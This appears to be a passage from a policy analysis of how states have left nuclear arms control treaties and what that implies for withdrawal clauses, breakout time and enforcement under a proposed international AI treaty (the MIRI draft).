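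None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants. But he could not rule out that it had moved uranium elsewhere, which is mainly what inspections are meant to detect.

By mid-November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for seventeen months. If Iran now gave notice, the other members of the NPT would have three months' warning of its legal departure, but they would not know how close it was to a weapon at the start of that period. A notice period protects members much less if inspectors have already lost access.

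Iran's threat is also a weaker restraint on the IAEA because the agency has little access left to lose. A formal withdrawal would still matter, because the Board can demand access and find Iran in breach only while Iran remains in the treaty. Baghaei said in October that Iran was aware of its obligations for as long as it belonged to the treaty, according to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026).

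## What follows when a great power leaves an arms control treaty?

North Korea and Iran both faced stronger countries that could punish them for leaving the NPT. No country could punish the United States or Russia in the same way when they left other treaties, because each can veto UN sanctions and has enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. China has both protections too. An AI treaty would depend on the United States and China, so the American and Russian withdrawals are probably a better guide to how either country might leave than the North Korean and Iranian cases.

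### The ABM Treaty, 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, because both sides feared that such defences would lead each to build more missiles to get through the other's. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The American note, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the end of the Soviet Union and the efforts of other states and terrorists to acquire weapons of mass destruction and missiles. It contained no accusation against Russia. The United States said it was leaving because it "must develop, test, and deploy" missile defences that the treaty banned.

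Lawyers have disagreed about whether these reasons met the supreme-interests clause. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, cites Penney's argument that the Soviet collapse could not justify leaving ten years later, but that the newer threats might. Ahlström doubted that the spread of missiles fell within the subject matter of a treaty about missile defences. Evans replies that such defences are meant to stop missiles, which seems right.

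But on that reading a state may leave because of what outsiders are doing. The narrower clause that Harriman took to Moscow in 1963 would not have allowed this exit, since the United States alleged neither a Russian breach nor a forbidden defence built by anyone else. A member of an AI treaty could copy the American note almost word for word, arguing that it must develop dangerous AI because others are doing so.

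The ABM Treaty had no inspectors. Each side monitored the other by satellite and could continue to do so after the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later, the United States broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska.

Russia responded mildly at first to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. It gave up START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force, but Evans notes that it did not dispute the American reasons for leaving. The Soviet Union had once said that such a withdrawal would justify leaving START I, the main treaty on long-range weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia stayed in START I anyway and negotiated a further treaty that capped each side's deployed warheads at 2,200.

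Russia's long-term response was less mild. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and said Russia had worked on them intensively since the American withdrawal, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. RFE/RL reported that they included a nuclear-armed underwater drone and Sarmat, a heavy missile that carries more warheads than its predecessor. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia would have had to replace its ageing missiles anyway. But START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, such as Sarmat, and an underwater drone makes most sense as a way around missile defences.

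### The INF Treaty, 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing Russia's "continued non-compliance". Russia denied the charge and suspended its obligations the same day. NATO's Secretary General and Britain supported the American decision.

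The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed their declared missiles, so the notice period could not preserve any inspections. The accusation was therefore based on American intelligence, and other countries had no neutral inspectors' report to consult.

Less than three weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. Russia said the speed of the test proved bad faith. China had already said that Washington wanted to be free to seek a military advantage. Evans thinks these suspicions had some justification but did not affect the withdrawal's validity. The test doesn't show why the United States withdrew, since a government that expected the treaty to fail because of Russian cheating would also have prepared a missile. Evans adds that Russia probably accepted the exit so readily because the treaty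 no longer suited it either.

Russia then promised not to deploy missiles of this class in any region where the United States had not done so. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. The promise had lasted six years, but without inspectors nobody outside Russia could establish how much Russia had held back.

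### Open Skies, 2020–21

Of these cases, the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 most resembles an AI monitoring authority, because it provided for monitoring without limiting any weapons. It let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. A member could leave on six months' notice without citing extraordinary events.

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. It complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and that Russia used its own flights to study American infrastructure it might attack. Several European governments shared the complaint about restrictions but regretted the decision to leave. Flights remained lawful during the notice period, although the pandemic stopped them for part of 2020. The United States left that November.

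After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the photographs to Washington. Russia asked the remaining members for written assurances that they would not share the photographs and would still let it fly over American bases in Europe. It wasn't satisfied with their answers, gave notice in June 2021 and left in December. Meanwhile, the Biden administration had decided not to rejoin, and the US Air Force had retired its observation aircraft.

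### Suspending New START, 2023

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In some of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. Neither country ever used the treaty's withdrawal clause.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, saying that sanctions hampered its own inspectors' travel. On 21 February 2023 Putin "suspended" the treaty. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine before Russia would resume participation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.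 Russia also stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required, and the United States then withheld its own.

Suspension gave Russia several advantages over withdrawal. It took effect at once and did not require a statement of extraordinary events. It also left the treaty's limits in place, and Russia said it would keep observing them. Russia dropped the inspections and kept the rest of the treaty, which the general law of treaties normally doesn't allow. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, but its only stronger option was to withdraw, which would also have freed Russia from the limits.

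The suspension made it harder to be certain whether Russia was complying. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits afterwards, but in its report on 2024 it could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this judgement relied on intelligence from satellites and similar sources, not on inspections.

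An AI treaty would be vulnerable to the same tactic. A government could stop admitting inspectors over an unrelated dispute while insisting that it still observed the ban, and the other members would have to either accept a ban they could not verify or give it up. A withdrawal clause with even a long notice period would not help them, because the government would not have formally withdrawn.

### What has replaced New START?

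Nothing has replaced New START since it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its central limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance, in particular by expanding its missile defences. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026) reports that condition, which revived the dispute over the ABM Treaty. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered it. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) records that he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" on the day New START expired.

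The American case for letting the treaty lapse was mainly about China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026). China refuses to negotiate limits because its arsenal, though growing quickly, is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

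There has been some contact since. The United States and Russia restored a high-level military channel in February, and American officials met Russian and then Chinese counterparts in Geneva later that month. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no arms control negotiations with either Russia or China in any format.

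The arms control expert Nikolai Sokov considers an informal cap on warheads largely symbolic because it would not bring back inspections, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* He thinks it would still make the next few years very slightly more predictable.

### How exit spreads

A state usually accepts limits on itself in return for limits on a rival. Suppose it gains b from the rival's restraint and loses c from its own. Staying in the treaty is worth b − c while the rival stays, but −c once the rival has left. The state may then leave too, even if it was content before and has no complaint against the inspectors.

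Russia's exit from Open Skies fits this pattern closely, as does its suspension of the INF Treaty on the day the United States gave notice of withdrawal. Russia's decision to stay in START I after the United States left the ABM Treaty also fits, because the United States was still in START I and Russian restraint still secured American restraint. These few cases suggest that a withdrawal is more likely to prompt other parties to leave the same treaty than to leave a different one.

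A country outside a treaty can also make it less valuable to its members. As China built more weapons, Russian restraint alone was worth less to the United States. An AI treaty that included both the United States and China would avoid that problem, but a capable AI programme in a third country could recreate it.

A government might stay in an AI treaty alone if it believed that superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it. It would then lose little by complying, since it would not want to build superintelligence anyway. But it would need to hold that belief firmly while a rival went ahead, and its opponents at home would surely say that it was letting the rival win.

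### How much harm did the exits do?

Defenders of the American exits can point out that the United States gave proper notice each time, and that it left the INF treaty over what it and its allies considered a serious violation. No rapid build-up followed the ABM exit. Deployed arsenals kept shrinking, and by February 2018 the United States and Russia had both met New START's limit of 1,550 warheads.

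The Arms Control Association (2001) warned on the day of the ABM notice that leaving could damage relations with Russia and China and undermine efforts to limit the spread of weapons. Critics now have a stronger argument because nobody has rebuilt what the exits removed. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Their analysis came from a two-day research event, so the exact numbers may need checking, but the decline is large.

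Both sides have a good case, partly because defenders look at the years just after each exit, when little happened, while critics look at the decades since. The exits may also have been more a symptom of worsening relations than a cause, and the war in Ukraine would probably have ended New START's inspections even if the earlier treaties had survived. The exit from Open Skies is harder to defend on those grounds, because the United States gave up a legal right to fly over Russia and gained little beyond an end to Russian flights over its own territory.

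It is too early to judge the end of New START. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes both countries as poised to deploy more weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists estimate what they could add from their reserves:

- The United States could load up to 800 weapons onto bombers, many of them within days or weeks.
- It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and up to 400 to its land-based missiles more slowly.
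- Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds of weapons to its bombers.

The United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals, though the Federation of American Scientists considers a maximum increase highly unlikely. New START had limited spare launchers to make a sudden expansion harder, but it did not limit warheads in storage. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if it limited training runs but let members keep large stocks of chips.

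### Why an AI exit could be more dangerous

When nuclear inspections ended, each side could still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. If an AI treaty's members lost their inspectors, they would therefore know much less about one another than the nuclear powers still do.

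The nuclear exits also left deterrence in place. American missile defences could not stop a full Russian attack in 2002, so Russia could still destroy the United States and did not need to respond quickly. Extra warheads add little once a country has enough to retaliate, but a lead in AI might keep growing if the leader used its systems to build better ones. That lead might eventually let the leader disable the other side's weapons.

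Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Rivals might catch up quickly, and nuclear weapons might still deter a country with much better AI. A state might also hesitate to leave if it expected others to sabotage its data centres, although striking a nuclear power would be extremely risky. But if Washington or Beijing thought a lead could be decisive, it would have good reason to start racing as soon as the other gave notice, because waiting patiently, as Russia did in 2002, would be too risky.

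## How soon after giving notice could a state build forbidden AI?

The case against easy exit rests on breakout time, the time a state needs to build what a treaty forbids once it decides to break or leave the treaty. North Korea tested its first bomb 45 months after announcing its exit from the NPT. A state that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could exceed the treaty's training limit within a day of its duties ending, though nobody knows how much longer it would need to build superintelligence.

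### How long a training run takes

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

- training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 40 per cent is a reasonable utilisation for a large run. A state with 100,000 H100s could therefore perform:

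- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed it would reach 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, in about 7 hours. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was large for 2025, would take about 145 days. The table also covers other numbers of chips and a run a hundred times larger.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |
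| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 40 years |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, rather than the five in the table, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Their assumptions would cut every time in the table by more than half, but the number of chips matters far more. A state with 100,000 chips trains more than six thousand times as fast as one with 16, so breakout time depends mainly on whether a departing state keeps its chips.

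Under the MIRI draft, a withdrawing state would probably already have the chips it needed. Large data centres can stay in private hands and keep running existing models under inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might let a state build forbidden AI too quickly for anyone to stop it. They think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the treaty dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them. They kept the chips so people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the ban.

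Secret clusters are a smaller danger than declared ones, at least with present algorithms. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the training limit in a month but would need 40 years to match a large training run from 2025. To reach the frontier, a state would have to use the chips that inspectors already know about, and it could do so openly once it had left the agreement.

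Some proposed checks would leave chips in place but limit how fast they can exchange data, which makes large training runs harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could easily escape the limit if it depends only on networking equipment. A government that changed its priorities could presumably replace the equipment and use its chips for training again.

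### A state without chips

A state that had given up its data centres would have to build new ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. A state with 100,000 H100s in storage would need about nine months in total, with four months for building and 145 days for training. Finke warns that building times could shorten, particularly if data centres of the smallest size that the treaty restricts became easier to build.

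A state without chips in storage would have to get some, and few companies make the parts. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. Since the MIRI draft denies chips to non-members, most countries that withdrew without any would be unable to build forbidden AI for years.

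China is a partial exception, because it has an emerging chip industry. A country that kept its chip factories could start with few chips and still become dangerous later, because a factory can produce chips for much longer than the few years an AI chip typically lasts. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a state that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. Their draft therefore requires the Executive Council to consider the risk of withdrawal before it approves a sale of chip-making equipment. The Council may also cap annual world production of AI chips to prevent members from stockpiling them for a quick breakout.

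### What the formula leaves out

A departing state could start from an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Companies keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of their finished models, and anyone can download the weights of many others. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A state using 100,000 H100s to train one of these further would pass the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models in about 42 minutes.

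Better algorithms could also shorten the run. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year despite the research ban, a 145-day run would take about five days after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at that rate. A state that secretly made a discovery of that size would have a strong reason to leave, and the other members might not know why.

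The state could do much of the preparation before giving notice. Its engineers could write training code, collect data and plan the power supply without using many chips, so inspectors who watch data centres might see none of it. By the time the notice period ended, the state might only have to start the training run.

The formula also leaves out factors that would slow the departing state. Developers have to do many experiments before a large training run, fix failures during it, and test the model afterwards. Engineers who had spent ten years under a ban would probably be slow at first.

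Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, and this is the largest gap. Scher and colleagues admit this and set their limits low because of it. If superintelligence took 5 × 10^28 FLOP with present algorithms, a state with 100,000 H100s would need 40 years, so it would have to build many more data centres to have a realistic chance. If some further training of an existing model were enough, the same state might need only days. This range is far wider than the difference between a three-month and a twelve-month notice period.

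So the calculation shows how soon a state could break the treaty's limits, which may be long before it could build superintelligence. The other members would still have to react to the violation, because they wouldn't know how close the state was to superintelligence.

### How fast is AI improving?

Recent progress gives a rough idea of how much can change during a notice period. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. On METR's original chart, this length doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would double three times in a year, so if the best model could do tasks of one working day when a state gave notice, the best model a year later could do tasks of eight working days. Over the NPT's three-month notice period, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.7.

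*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest evidence and reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The evidence covers much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

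The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put growth over twelve months at about 6.6 to 10 times. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

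A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This matters for breakout because building superintelligence would surely involve messy research whose answers can't be checked automatically. But the OpenAI comparison covers only a few months, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

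All these measurements also come from a world without a treaty, where companies compete and keep adding chips. If a departing state obeyed the ban throughout its notice period, its models should hardly improve in that time. The eightfold change is a better guide to what a state might gain from a year of cheating before it left or a year of open racing afterwards.

### Does AI research speed itself up yet?

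Breakout could be much faster if AI systems did the research themselves, because each better model would help produce the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In early November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of it so far, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months,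 but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The study has large weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

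METR's findings also suggest that no self-sustaining loop has begun. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous work is not yet the main source of progress, though there are signs that it will soon matter more. METR's own test is further evidence, since the models designed no useful evaluations. People still do most of the choosing of what to investigate, which is a large part of research.

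Readers disagree about how long that will last. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that the acceleration was faster than several informed observers had expected. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet obstacles. A doubling of speed is a large change, and it seems fair to treat recursive self-improvement within a few years as a real possibility.

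If a treaty came into force before such a loop began, a departing state would still depend on human researchers. If the treaty came later, the state would leave with stored models that could do research for it before it trained anything new. Scher and colleagues note that such models could compensate for limited hardware by finding better algorithms. Their draft mainly restricts training, and they concede that in this case a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would need more invasive inspections.

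### Why breakout gets faster during a pause

A treaty could also become easier to break the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI, but the number of chips keeps growing, and total computing power doubles every six months. Gan asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed while the leader stayed paused.

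A follower that gave notice at the start of the pause could build forbidden AI in 12 months, twice its original lag behind the leader. It gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. Later in the pause, it has more chips and catches up sooner. A follower with as much computing power as the leader is faster still, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

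| Months into the pause | Weaker follower catches up after | Follower with equal computing power catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |

The leader's visible advantage stays the same throughout the pause, so a government that compared only the best models on each side would miss the change. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret programme would catch the follower before it overtook the leader if the programme began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later. If the two countries started with equally good models, the one that cheated would be ahead at once.

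Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. They assume that members keep adding chips freely, which the production cap in the MIRI draft could prevent. But Gan still seems right that a ban on training makes withdrawal more dangerous every year if it lets members accumulate chips.

Being overtaken may matter less when the follower is weak. In Gan's main example, a follower that breaks out at the start passes the leader, but the leader resumes when the planned 36-month pause ends and is still the first to build AI better than human experts in every field. This is because the leader's own research is much faster and the follower has nobody left to learn from. A weaker state would therefore gain from breaking out mainly if a temporary lead were useful in itself. This offers little reassurance if the United States or China withdraws, because each has a strong research base.

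### What could others do with a warning?

Supporters of easy exit can rightly reply that a state that gives notice, unlike one that cheats, at least warns the others. In Gan's model, the time to detect a secret programme plus the time to restart one's own must be shorter than the follower's catch-up time. An honest notice makes detection unnecessary and lets the others prepare before the race begins. Gan considers restart delays of one or two months, so the twelve-month notice period in the MIRI draft would leave them plenty of time to restart.

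Besides bargaining with the departing state, the other members could stop selling it chips and equipment, but this would work slowly. An embargo would hardly affect a state that already had 100,000 chips and needed them for only 145 days, though it would do much more against a state that had not yet built its data centres.

The members could also get their own data centres and engineers ready to resume training on the day the notice expired. This would protect a country with plenty of chips from falling behind, but a country without them would have to depend on a powerful ally. These preparations would also turn one state's departure into the general race that the treaty exists to prevent.

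A government might not want to join that race even if it could. In one version of Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At those odds the leader does better to keep pausing than to race in response to a breakout, so its threat to resume isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. A departing state therefore has less reason to fear competition from governments that are more convinced superintelligence would be a disaster.

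That leaves sabotage or military force. The MIRI draft gathers chips into declared sites partly so that other states can disable them if necessary, and a year's warning would give those states time to plan. But the departing state could use the same year to protect itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller describes how a state racing to build AI that can do most human work might avoid an attack on its programme. It could harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure rivals, for example through openness or by sharing technology. A state that left in order to race could disperse its chips as soon as inspections ended, and a nuclear power could make a very convincing threat to retaliate.

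A warning could even cause the attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. James Fearon doubts that AI could enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test the strike in advance and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. Fearon's argument seems persuasive, but Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expected a rival to make a decisive breakthrough soon after the notice expired would have a reason to attack while inspectors could still tell it where the chips were.

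Advance warning is most useful when the departing state has few chips, has kept its promises until then, and faces members that are able and willing to respond. It is least useful against a great power that keeps its data centres, because that state can finish its preparations during the notice period and begin training as soon as the period ends. Warning also fails if the state has already cheated, because the forbidden programme would be running while the other members were still preparing for it to start.

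## What do draft AI treaties say about leaving?

The withdrawal clauses in draft AI treaties are mostly copied from arms control treaties. The MIRI draft's clause is too, but it adds two conditions. A departing state must first give up its AI chips, and although it is no longer inspected after it leaves, the members may still use force against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

### Article XV of the MIRI draft

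Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues note that such treaties can still end if a new one replaces them or a member's departure makes them ineffective, as happened to the INF Treaty. Members would review the agreement every three years, but it would continue whatever they concluded.

The second paragraph repeats the supreme-interests clause almost word for word and requires twelve months' notice. It omits two requirements that the NPT's drafters had added. The departing state doesn't have to name the extraordinary events, and it has to notify only the Coalition Technical Body, not the other members or the Security Council. A state with a grievance against the inspectors would therefore send its notice to the body it was complaining about. It could publish its reasons anyway, but a state leaving to race could keep its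 reasons private.

The third paragraph goes further than any earlier withdrawal clause that Scher and colleagues readily found. During the twelve months, the state must help the Technical Body and the council members certify that, after it leaves, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI, including any system above the treaty's training thresholds. The state must either move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with assets such as chipmaking equipment, to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

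A departing state would lose its data centres, and with them most ordinary commercial AI, while a member can keep running today's models in its own data centres under inspection. Article XV offers no payment for the hardware and doesn't provide for its return if the state rejoins. The Netherlands, one of the few smaller members whose departure could hurt the AI industry, would probably have to hand over its advanced chipmaking machines before it left.

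Certification would work better for hardware than for knowledge. The state would keep its engineers, could keep clusters of up to 16 chips, and could easily hide copies of model weights. So "unable" can only mean unable until the state rebuilds its data centres, which could take many years if it had also lost its chip factories.

The last paragraph of Article XV keeps Article XII in force against a state that has left. Article XII defines the Protective Actions.

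### What Protective Actions allow

A member may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence or about to start. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the programme through cyber operations, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force.

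Article XII also sets limits:

- The acting member may not use the action to take territory or resources, or to change a government.
- It must minimise harm to civilians wherever practical.
- It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or the acting member decides that the threat has passed.

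In return, the other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it. Scher and colleagues explain that treaties usually leave such threats implicit. They made the threat explicit in their draft because a clear threat deters better and written rules may prevent misuse.

Those rules have a weak point, because the member taking action judges for itself whether the evidence shows that the departing state is dangerous. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The departing state has similar discretion, since it decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger.

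Even a relatively small training run might be enough to trigger an attack. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI draft from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires members to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. A state that had left the treaty could therefore face Protective Actions for training a model with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024.

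The legal basis is also uncertain. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in the usual sense, though the draft argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act first. Treaty drafters can make some duties survive withdrawal, as Article XV seems intended to do, but they can't override the Charter's rules on force, because the Charter prevails over other treaties.

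Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the NPT, as a precedent for acting against a former member. But the Security Council adopted that resolution under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, whereas the MIRI draft lets a single member act alone. Their examples of Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran are closer to this. Iran was still in the NPT both times, and it responded to the strikes by keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. An AI authority that relied on force might lose its inspections in the same way.

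### Leaving the institution but not the ban

A state that completed its withdrawal would gain fairly little. It would no longer have to admit inspectors, report training runs or accept foreign auditors in its companies. It would also be free to retaliate against Protective Actions, since only members promise not to. But it would lose its large clusters, its access to new chips, and the right to raise a formal complaint under the treaty, including one about the misuse of Protective Actions.

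The MIRI Technical Governance Team defends these terms by arguing that departing states are unusually dangerous. It expects the coalition to include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware, so a state that leaves may have far more chips than one that never joined. If such a state rushed to build superintelligence, the others would probably try to sabotage it. But if they had their own chips and weren't sure the sabotage would work, they might abandon the treaty and join the race.

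The duty to surrender chips also helps other governments judge why a state is leaving, which is hard under the NPT because a withdrawal in protest can look like the start of a weapons programme. A state that really handed over its clusters could hardly be leaving to race ahead on AI. An honest state could therefore leave in protest and prove its good faith, but only by giving up an entire industry.

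If a state had to surrender its chips to leave, its threat to leave would restrain the authority very little. Losing the chips would make leaving much less attractive, even to a cautious state with no wish to race, so the authority could treat such a state badly for a long time before leaving became the better choice. A country with few chips would lose less by leaving, but its departure would put little pressure on the authority.

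The case is harder if a state gives notice, keeps its data centres and says it will only run existing models. It has broken Article XV, but Protective Actions require evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that a departing state forgoes the right to AI infrastructure "in the eyes of all parties", but this doesn't settle whether having chips is enough evidence to justify an attack. Once the inspectors had gone, the other members couldn't easily check how the chips were being used. They might bomb a state that was telling the truth, or wait too long to stop one that was lying.

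Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would need separate terms. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspection through a declaration or special arrangement, as it does in the nuclear field, without joining the treaty. Article XV applies only to parties, so the arrangement would need its own rules on leaving.

### Refusing an amendment

Exit matters more in the MIRI draft because members outside the Executive Council have no other formal way to refuse a new rule. Article XIV lets them recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them. If they can't accept an amendment, they must leave or break the treaty.

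The Council could also weaken or remove the withdrawal clause. Nothing in Article XIV protects Article XV from amendment, so the United States and China could agree, without anyone else's consent, to lengthen the notice period or abolish the right to leave. A withdrawal clause is a poor check on an authority if the governments that control the authority can remove the clause.

Scher and colleagues comment that amendments need "substantial support from the parties". That doesn't match their draft, and may be left over from the earlier version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which required every member to accept an amendment. The earlier version has a nearly identical withdrawal clause, but members depend on it much less because any of them can block an amendment and stay. In that version, a conference of all the members sets overall policy, and the Council has 15 members, ten of them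 elected. A majority of the Council could still change the training limits and the definition of banned research, so a single member could not block every change.

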